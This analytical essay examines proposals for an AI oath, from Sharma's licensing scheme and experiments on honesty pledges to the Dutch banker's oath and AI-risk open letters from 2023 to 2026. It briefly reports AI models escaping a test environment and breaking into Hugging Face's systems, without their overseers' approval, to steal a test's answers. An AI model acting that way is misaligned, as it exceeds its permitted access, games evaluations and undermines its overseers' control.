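OCTAI, an Oxford project on theology and AI, planned a two-day, invitation-only workshop at the University of Oxford to draft the first version of an "Oxford Oath" for scientists, engineers and others in the industry. The oath was to rest on theological reasoning but also suit secular people. Most of the 22 listed participants were theologians or philosophers. The others included a neurologist, a lawyer who advises on AI, a data scientist who had worked at Pinterest and the head of a company that builds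 AI for rare languages. None came from a company at the forefront of AI. The organisers intended to circulate the oath through industry leaders, a journal and the press, and to ask practitioners how well it worked. Their plan for spreading it did not include a body to administer the oath or judge whether anyone had broken it.

### Why medicine is a difficult model

Arguments for modeling an AI oath on the Hippocratic Oath often start with a mistake about what doctors do. The phrase "First, do no harm" does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath, though the idea does, and not all doctors swear the oath. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, and Weaver both report that most medical schools do not require it, while Siafakas writes that most medical students at Western universities still take it. They may be counting different things, since many schools use modern oaths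 that share little with the Greek one beyond its name.

The more serious difficulty is that medicine has much more than an oath. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined what happens when AI borrows the principles of medical ethics without the institutions that make them work. By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of principle for AI, and many resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt was writing about principles in general, but his argument applies at least as strongly to oaths.

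Doctors may disagree about what health is and how to restore it, but they agree that it is the patient's health they must look after. They also have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put another person's interests first. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. Suppose an engineer writes software that warns soldiers when someone is approaching their camp. The same line of code may help the soldiers, harm the person approaching, and serve her employer's shareholders. She cannot tell from "do no harm" which of them comes first. Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, inadvertently illustrated the problem in 2004 when he adapted a nurses' pledge for programmers. In the version that Weaver quotes, the programmer vows to do no harm "to the software entrusted to me".

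Developers also have to follow their employers' orders. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals put pressure on doctors too, but argues that this pressure is weaker and that regulation limits how far a hospital can put money before patients. Employees of a private company owe their main duties to shareholders. He sees some hope in the protests at Google, but thinks it unacceptable that the public should have to rely on developers' personal convictions, when developers often suffer badly for acting on them. This is a strong objection to any oath with no institution behind it, because such an oath relies almost entirely on personal conviction. Google later dismissed protesters, which supports his point about what developers risk.

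A surgeon usually sees the result of an operation, but even a conscientious AI developer may never learn what harm her work did. Large teams in several countries may build a system that no one person fully understands, and the people it hurts may not know that an AI was involved. Investigators can rarely trace a failure to one decision. An oath makes each person answer for her own acts, so when harm comes from many small, individually reasonable acts, everyone involved may have kept the oath.

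Finally, nobody can bar an AI developer from the profession. Medical boards examine hard cases and punish bad doctors, and medicine has revised its rules after disasters, as it did with the Nuremberg Code of 1947 after the Nazi doctors' experiments. Software engineering has no licence and no settled standard of care, and Mittelstadt calls the codes of the main computing societies short and theoretical. Siafakas's proposed penalty, losing the right to work in AI, would require a body that grants that right.

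Weaver recognised that AI developers have no school they must all attend, and so no natural moment for everyone to take an oath. He proposed that companies, universities and government agencies require it of new staff and print it in their handbooks, which often form part of the employment contract. That could make the oath legally binding, but only between the employee and her employer. An engineer who refused to build a weapon would have to persuade the company that wanted it that she was right. The law's limits here did not greatly trouble Weaver, because he thought that considerations in developers' minds are often more effective than legal rules. Experiments on oaths give some evidence on whether he was right.

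People in the field were divided when D'Agostino asked them. John Nosta, a member of Google Health's advisory board, thought an oath was "more of a 'feel good' tactic than a practical solution". Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, acknowledged that AI workers need no licence and may never meet the people they affect most, but saw this as a reason to want an oath. She thought an oath would at least put the community's expectations in writing.

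Siafakas replied to the sceptics that AI researchers still had time to adopt an oath because superintelligent AI did not yet exist. He suspected that the oaths for scientists proposed by the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist Joseph Rotblat had failed because they came after scientists had built nuclear bombs. His argument may be fair for superintelligence, but he was probably too late on weapons, given the reported drone attacks in Libya the year before.

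### Sharma's proposal: license the engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, accepts most of the critics' claims about AI and concludes that the field should become more like medicine. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. The oath in her title is mostly a figure of speech. She offers no text for engineers to recite and focuses on the institutions that other authors left out.

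Sharma starts from engineering decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the course of the disease, some of them within weeks. One review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames the technical errors of poor data and weak methods, but also the ethical error of marketing unfinished tools to desperate hospitals. She thinks that governments lack the expertise and speed to prevent such errors on their own, that companies have too much influence over regulators, and that people harmed by AI seldom win in court. She therefore turns to the engineers, because they know the most and act first.

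Sharma's reform would begin in universities. Many already teach similar AI courses, but few require students to study safety, security or ethics, and she would make these subjects part of the degree. Graduates would then need a licence to build commercial AI products. American states license most professions, but Sharma wants a federal board because AI products easily cross state borders. The board would include members of the public, and she suggests that half its members be people who do not practise AI engineering.

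The board would first have to decide who counts as an AI engineer. Training a model would certainly require a licence, but collecting the data or testing the finished model might not. Sharma would leave such questions to the board so that the answers could change. She exempts academic research and open-source work, just as a scientist studying a new drug in a laboratory is not practising medicine. In the drone case, the contractor and the engineer at the AI company would probably need licences. The academic would not, and whether the safety researcher needed one would depend on how the board classified her work.

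Sharma next calls for standards modeled on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, rather than another list of principles. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria in practice and taking public comments before publishing the edition she describes. By comparison, she finds the existing AI standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Association for Computing Machinery "threadbare". The AI profession would have to write rules detailed enough that an engineer, or a tribunal, could tell whether a particular piece of work complied.

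Malpractice liability would then let injured people sue individual engineers, even if they had never bought the product or signed a contract. This would partly make up for the lack of a patient, because the engineer would owe a legal duty to strangers whom her work foreseeably harmed. It would also protect careful engineers, because a jury would have to use expert evidence to compare the defendant with competent members of the profession, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it may decide that a whole industry has been careless. An engineer who followed a respected minority view would usually not be liable. Courts have refused to apply this standard to programmers, partly because programmers have no licence, so the liability depends on licensing.

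Sharma only partly addresses a weakness in this approach. If courts judge engineers by what other engineers customarily do, and engineers customarily release products too early, then doing so is not malpractice. The written standards would have to be stricter than current practice from the beginning, but the people best qualified to write them are those whose practice she criticizes.

The last part of the scheme is a disciplinary tribunal, which could fine engineers, order them to retrain, restrict their work, or suspend or revoke their licences. Sharma uses the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, to explain how a tribunal could deal with harm that many people helped cause. An engineer had verbally approved a dangerous change to the design, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own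 part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests.

This is a good answer for an AI system with one purpose, such as a tool that reads X-rays. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows all its uses when the engineer approves it. A walkway only has to hold people up, but an engineer who approved a chatbot could reasonably ask whether her seal covered what an army did with it two years later.

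### What a licence would change for someone who refuses

Sharma's best argument is that an AI company could not order a licensed engineer to break her profession's rules, just as a hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if the result would be malpractice. She says that Meta, for example, could not make its staff publish a very capable model if the profession had decided that publishing such models was against the public interest. Employers would probably also pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask for dangerous shortcuts. In October 2026 she told Gosier that engineers could dissent from an order "without having to resign" (Gosier, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, 2026).

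That would improve on the position of the employees who opposed Project Maven, who could petition, resign or hope for a transfer. It also weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work. A manager can reassign a job that one engineer refuses because of a personal pledge, but a licensing rule that forbids the job applies to everyone in the country who could legally take it over.

The rule might not cover weapons. Sharma points out that professions sometimes refuse work that the state permits. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to assist in torture, and doctors have also renounced using their skills to carry out executions. She thinks AI engineers might similarly refuse to build face recognition for the police until officers had proper training. But the medical association is a private body and can condemn executions without the government's permission. A federal licensing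 board could end an engineer's career, which the association cannot do to a doctor, but Congress would define the board's powers. If Congress wanted autonomous weapons, it could easily exempt military work from the board's rules.

### Objections to licensing

Economists and lawyers have long complained that licences protect the people who hold them. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the requirements are hard to defend. On average, cosmetologists must train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Critics argue that such rules keep out newcomers and raise prices without improving the service.

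Sharma concedes the bad examples but denies that they discredit licensing as a whole. She says even its harshest critics accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of a service, and that AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. She is surely right that this describes AI better than hairdressing. But licensing would improve AI only if an examination could identify the engineers who will build safer systems, and the companies releasing risky products today already employ some of the best-qualified people in the field.

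Another objection is that the science is too young. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has suggested treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers because they agree on so few standards. Sharma argues that becoming a profession would force them to develop standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, yet medicine still forbids the worst practices. Her history of medicine supports her up to a point. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons kept using instruments they had dropped. Doctors became more competent after a wave of lawsuits pushed them towards licences, longer training and common standards. But medicine had already had an oath for more than two thousand years, which weakens the case for relying on an oath alone.

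Professions can also be reluctant to punish their own members. State medical boards lack money and staff, and Sharma quotes the public complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She proposes proper funding, open proceedings, lay members and, if necessary, handing enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, much as the US securities regulator enforces accounting standards. These remedies are sensible, but each moves the scheme closer to government regulation, whose weaknesses were her reason for proposing a profession.

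She relies on the same commission to stop the board from keeping out competitors, citing a Supreme Court decision that exposed licensing boards to antitrust law. But that case concerned a state board of dentists, and it is less clear that the commission could act against the federal board she wants. She also argues that licences would help small companies, because an engineer who left a large firm could show investors a credential of her own. Licensing companies or models would instead favour firms that could afford the paperwork.

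An American licence would also have little effect on engineers in other countries. In her interview with Gosier, Sharma said the United States would not slow AI development unless its rivals agreed to do the same, because comparably powerful models were coming out of China. This rivalry could make Congress unwilling to let a professional board delay American products.

Creating the profession could also take years. Sharma accepts this in her article, but answers that the same is true of most regulation. That answer was less reassuring by the time of the interview. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without their overseers' approval, and Sharma said she had not expected rogue AI "to be this soon". She told Gosier that professionalisation was "not a quick fix", and put more weight on letting engineers meet, share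 information and learn from one another. They could start doing that without waiting for Congress, but until the law required a licence, their association would have no more power over its members than the ACM has now.

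## Whether oaths and codes change conduct

Weaver expected an oath to work mainly through developers' consciences, even where the law did little to enforce it. The computing society ACM similarly intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

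Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

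The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so McNamara and colleagues compared the code with general encouragement rather than with no mention of ethics. They measured what people said they would do, and no participant made a pledge. In other fields, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code in front of them, and others found no effect.

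When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that a vivid example may influence conduct more than a list of principles, but students who follow corporate scandals might already care more about ethics.

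### Promises made just before a temptation

An oath requires more of people than a code does, because they have to promise something. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths that 44 expert researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. The 21,506 participants, from Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could gain real money by evading tax. A comparison group took no oath.

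Ten of the 21 oaths improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If none of the oaths worked, about one would still look effective by chance at the usual statistical threshold, so ten is good evidence that some of them did. The other eleven had no clear effect, although experts had chosen them too. Zickfeld and colleagues also asked experts and laypeople to predict which oaths would work best. Both groups failed, though the experts came closer. The wording of an oath evidently matters, but people are bad at judging which wording will work by reading it.

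Who knows about the promise also matters. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) describes a laboratory game with 607 participants. An adviser sees three cards, each with or without a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. More stars make the investment more likely to succeed. The adviser is paid whenever the investor invests, even if the investment fails, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

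Without an oath, about 10 per cent of advisers always told the truth. The share rose to about 40 per cent when advisers swore to be truthful but knew that the investors had not heard of the oath, and to about 75 per cent when everyone knew of it. Fear of exposure cannot explain the whole increase, because advisers also became less likely to tell deniable lies, which no card the investor might later see could contradict. The share who told such lies fell from 87 to 23 per cent when everyone knew of the oath. Advisers seem to have cared about the investor's opinion of them and about their own opinion of themselves.

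Investors' trust depended mainly on their experience with the advisers. By the end of the sessions, investors with honest advisers trusted them about equally whether or not they knew of the oath, and those with mostly dishonest advisers did not trust them much more for having sworn it. If AI engineers behaved like the advisers, an oath might make them more honest, but the public would trust them only after seeing the results.

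These experiments only loosely resemble an AI researcher's oath. Participants had the chance to cheat soon after they swore, while alone at a screen. They knew the correct number, so they were unlikely to misreport it by mistake. Honesty cost them only a small sum, and no manager was urging them to cheat.

The experiments show that a fresh promise can bring people closer to a standard they already accept, but they do not show that an old promise helps someone who is no longer sure what the standard requires. An image-recognition engineer who swore at her graduation to use her knowledge to harm no one may find, years later, that her firm has won an army contract for a drone. She may sincerely believe that the drone will save more lives than it takes, and may hear the same from her colleagues every day. If she refuses to work on it, she could lose her job. An oath sworn in front of family and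 classmates might still mean more to her than a few lines on a website meant to participants playing for small sums. None of these experiments followed anyone for long enough to find out.

### The Dutch banker's oath

The Netherlands requires an oath across its banking industry, and a disciplinary body enforces it. After the financial crisis, the share of Dutch people who trusted the financial sector fell from 53 per cent in 2009 to 26 per cent in 2014. Senior executives at financial institutions have had to take an oath since 2013. Since 2015, the law has required nearly everyone who works for a Dutch bank to take one, including outside staff whose work supports the bank's essential processes.

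Bankers swear, among other things, to keep confidential what others entrust to them. They also swear to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and in doing so to "make the customer's interests central" (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022, *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*). The customer is therefore roughly equivalent to the doctor's patient, a counterpart that Mittelstadt found missing in AI.

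According to a guide for staff from the NVB, the Dutch banking association, anyone can report a bank employee to an independent foundation. They can in principle do so up to five years after the act, even if the employee has left the bank. The foundation's director investigates and can reject the report, drop the case, agree a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, fine the employee up to €25,000 or ban them from banking for up to three years. Banks can check a register of past sanctions before hiring someone.

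The fullest account of how this has worked is *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* by Herregodts, Winter and colleagues (2024), an evaluation the foundation commissioned. By the end of 2023, the director had received 1,296 reports and the committee had issued 214 rulings, in an industry of about 69,000 people. Of these, 76 rulings led to bans for copying customers' signatures. Herregodts and colleagues set those aside and examined the other published rulings, 141 by their count. The committee upheld the complaint at least in part in 131 of them and imposed 101 temporary bans, 12 of them wholly or partly suspended. The bans ran from two weeks to three years, and about two thirds lasted six months or less.

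The most common offence, in 42 of the 141 rulings, was looking at customers' account details without a business reason. Other employees moved the bank's money to their own accounts, took confidential data home or claimed expenses for journeys they never made. NL Times' *Gambling, ethics issues prompt three dismissals over Banker's Oath violations* (2017) describes an employee who befriended an 85-year-old customer with mild dementia, took €4,750 from her account and gambled it away. The committee banned him and two others that June, for six to eighteen months.

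Dutch bankers can therefore lose their livelihood, at least temporarily, for breaking their oath. This does not seem to have happened to anyone who signed an AI pledge. But bankers already knew without an oath that stealing from customers is wrong, and the banks had usually acted before the rulings. In 114 of the 141 rulings, the employee no longer worked for the bank concerned, so the ruling mainly served to warn other banks.

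The public had lost trust in banks for different reasons, such as risky products and decisions that put profit before customers. The chair of the disciplinary committee told the evaluators that the system was meant to examine how bankers weigh those interests but almost never receives such cases. Three linked rulings in 2022 came closer to this kind of case, with employees accused of failing to make the moral judgement the oath demands when they prepared and announced a pay proposal for their bank's chief executive.

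The cases are like this largely because of who reports them. Customers and other outsiders made 905 of the 1,296 reports, but 95 per cent of the reports that led to a complaint before the committee came from banks. A bank has good reason to report a clerk who snooped on accounts, but little reason to report a manager who sold what the board told her to sell. Banks also differ greatly in how often they report. One of the four largest had made 215 reports, and another had made five.

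### Did the oath make bankers behave better?

Trust in the sector had recovered to 59 per cent by 2024. But the Dutch government had also rescued banks, tightened supervision and restricted risky products, so Herregodts and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish how much the disciplinary system contributed. They found little sign that banks learned from the rulings. In their survey of 763 bank employees, half either had not heard of the disciplinary rules or did not know what they involved. 74 per cent were unfamiliar with the rulings, but 65 per cent thought the system helped staff act with integrity. The banks chose which departments received the survey, so these figures are only indicative.

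Dutch researchers had earlier found that two thirds of the financial staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, replied that people who broke their oath would face disciplinary proceedings and could look for another job.

Weitzel and Kirchler measured conduct instead of opinions. They sent 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor asked about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it. A Dutch institute for household finance recommends a reserve of about €3,800 for such a customer, who could therefore buy the car from savings and still have enough left, so a loan would benefit only the bank.

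Advisers favoured the loan in 46.3 per cent of ordinary visits. The share fell to 29.9 per cent in visits where the auditor first mentioned having heard that every bank employee takes an oath and asked what it was for. In a third group of visits, the auditor asked how the bank protected its clients' interests without mentioning the oath, and the share did not fall significantly. Mentioning the oath therefore seems to have had an effect beyond reminding advisers that customers come first.

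This is some of the best evidence that a professional oath can affect conduct at work, but it shows only the effect of being reminded of the oath, because every adviser had sworn it and there were no unsworn bankers for comparison. Nearly half of the advisers who got no reminder still pushed an unnecessary loan. The reminder could have worked in several ways. Kingsuwankul and colleagues point out that an adviser who has to explain the oath's purpose is also thinking about ethics, and that she may suspect a customer who knows about the oath is more likely to file a complaint.

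Heese and co-authors (2023), as summarised by Kingsuwankul and colleagues, studied Dutch accountants using the introduction of an integrity pledge for holders of a professional accounting degree. Discretionary accruals fell in companies whose finance chief took the pledge, compared with companies whose finance chief was not subject to it. These accruals are accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement and can be used to flatter profits. The result comes from people's ordinary work rather than from a game, and it suggests that a pledge can influence senior people in that setting. However, it concerns honest reporting, which was already a duty for accountants.

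### Wording, timing and sanctions in an AI oath

This evidence suggests that an AI oath would do more to make engineers honest about safety than to make them refuse weapons work. An engineer who had to promise, on the day she submitted a model's test results, that she had left out no failures would be in much the same position as the participants who reported their income, because she would know the truth and face an immediate temptation to hide it. Siafakas's promise never to develop lethal weapons is at least specific, but there is no comparable evidence for a promise to avoid over-optimism, like the one in Etzioni's oath. Since even experts could not pick the best honesty oaths, anyone drafting an AI oath ought to test several versions on working engineers before asking a profession to swear one.

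An oath taken at graduation probably comes too early to work alone. The Dutch advisers changed their behaviour when somebody mentioned the oath in the conversation where it applied. Similarly, an AI company could ask engineers to reread and confirm their promise when they join a project, and again when the project gets a new customer. It would also help if their colleagues and customers knew about the promise. A public list of signatures lets them find out, but few people are likely to search thousands of names before a meeting.

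Sanctions are the hardest part to copy. A disciplinary body for AI that relied on employers' reports, as the Dutch one does in practice, would punish engineers who stole data or falsified tests. It would seldom hear about an engineer who helped build an autonomous weapon her company had sold, because the company would have to report her for doing what it asked. The body would need its own investigators and a reliable way for colleagues and outsiders to submit evidence. The Dutch director can open cases without a report but did so only 35 times up to 2023, relying almost entirely on news stories for leads. Some bankers called him too activist.

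Such a body could even make refusal harder. The Dutch committee has ruled against people who took sensitive information out of the bank. If an AI oath included the bankers' promise of confidentiality, a company could invoke that promise against an engineer who told the public about a secret weapons contract. The drafters would have to include an exception for whistleblowers from the start.

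## Statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and July 2026, researchers, executives and public figures signed six prominent public statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Most asked AI companies or governments to act, and one did not name anybody. None commits its signers to do or refuse anything in their own work, so the statements contain no promise that a disciplinary body could enforce. In March 2024, a much smaller group, scientists who use AI to design proteins, did make promises about their own laboratories.

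### The letter asking companies to pause

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter's request that all AI labs "immediately pause" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies did not agree to it quickly. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and the signers replied, "That point is now."

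The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the requested pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and would not affect other AI research or existing products. Over 1,100 people initially signed the letter. Among the signatories, Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page now shows 31,810 signatories.

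Few signers of the pause letter could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, so most of them would have given up nothing. The organisers cited as a precedent the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before a conference at Asilomar agreed safety rules in 1975. But the biologists who called for that halt stopped their own experiments, while most signers of the letter were asking other people to stop theirs.

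No leading company announced a pause. In May 2023 Google said that its next model, Gemini, was already in training.

### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT researchers Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers in person. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

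A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. They worried more about fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and people growing attached to chatbots. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most worried that countries would adapt the models for war.

They wanted attention from three groups. Some hoped to reach developers, and Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others hoped to reach governments, including the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Nearly all hoped the public would notice, and Baeza-Yates expected it would because of the famous names on the list.

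The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it, but the interviews still suggest caution about any long list of names. People can reasonably sign a request they only half agree with, but they should not make a promise on that basis. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, signed the request because its sentiment matched his beliefs "on average". If signers of the 2018 weapons pledge also signed mainly to draw attention to a cause, many of them are less committed than its wording implies, but there seem to be no similar interviews with them.

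### Musk and xAI

Musk incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, and announced it publicly that July. He did not break any commitment in the letter by doing this, though he has often been called a hypocrite for it. The signers had asked companies not to train models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, after six months had passed, and ranked it below GPT-4, so the company could have built Grok while fully observing the pause.

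Musk's decision to launch xAI is harder to reconcile with the letter's reasoning. The signers complained of an "out-of-control race" between AI labs, and he added a competitor to it. At the launch, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. The position is coherent, and most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were just as doubtful about a pause. But it means that readers could not tell from his signature what he would do next. Unlike the letter, the 2018 weapons pledge, which Musk also signed, contains a promise.

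### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a short statement that reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

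The sentence does not specify who should mitigate the risk. A chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run, describing the run as safety research.

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it and knows that the others do too. An engineer who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh. Once she has seen that Hinton and her own chief executive both signed the statement, she can raise the subject at work. A statement can achieve this without anyone promising anything. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that reducing the risk itself "will require global action".

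### Requests for treaties and bans

Later organisers asked governments for a more definite commitment. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025), launched on 22 September 2025, around the time of the United Nations General Assembly, urges governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, which signed as an organisation.

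The organisers give examples of red lines, such as weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and AI systems that copy themselves without permission, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Signatories need not endorse any particular red line, so Z.ai could sign without accepting a specific limit on its models. Enforcement would fall to a treaty, national regulators and perhaps an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy.

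In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments do not seem close to such an agreement. The organisers themselves hoped for something more modest by the end of the year, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and it had "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also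 lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' polling found 64 per cent support for the proposal and 5 per cent for the status quo. The pause proposed in 2023 would have lasted at least six months, whereas this ban could last for decades. The statement does not specify who would impose the ban or decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

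The same demand reappears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which dates from a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans and was published that March. Its 33 principles cover subjects from monopolies to children's use of chatbots. One calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Another repeats, almost word for word, the Asilomar principle on delegating decisions to AI, so it has the same gap on weapons. The declaration's website lists 908 individual signers and 313 organisations.

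Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is one of the 908. In November 2025 he had formed a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which he says would stay under human control. The declaration says the development of superintelligence "should be prohibited" until there is scientific consensus and public support, and a developer's good intentions do not meet either condition. However, this is a request for a law, so Suleyman can continue without breaking his word until one is passed. Signing still carries some risk for him, because if legislators enacted everything he signed, he might have to close his own team and could face prison for a catastrophe.

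### The letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

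The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down, although some headlines presented their statement as a call to do so. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that they wanted the option to exist later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

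akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on the first day, counted 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind and had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). One estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, who reports these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

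Unlike the employees who petitioned against Project Maven, the signers of this letter did not ask their employers for anything. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He thought the public would take a phrase such as "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing, probably correctly, that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signers. The drawback is that the signers never had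 to agree on what would justify a slowdown, or commit to supporting one when that point came.

### Would it help to slow down alone?

Signers have a serious reason not to promise anything. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to slow down for safety. If one slows down while the other keeps racing, it loses customers and influence, and the danger remains. If the other slows down, it can win the market by racing. Each company therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in Axios' headline. A promise by one company does not change the other's incentives, but a rule that binds both and includes a way to check compliance does.

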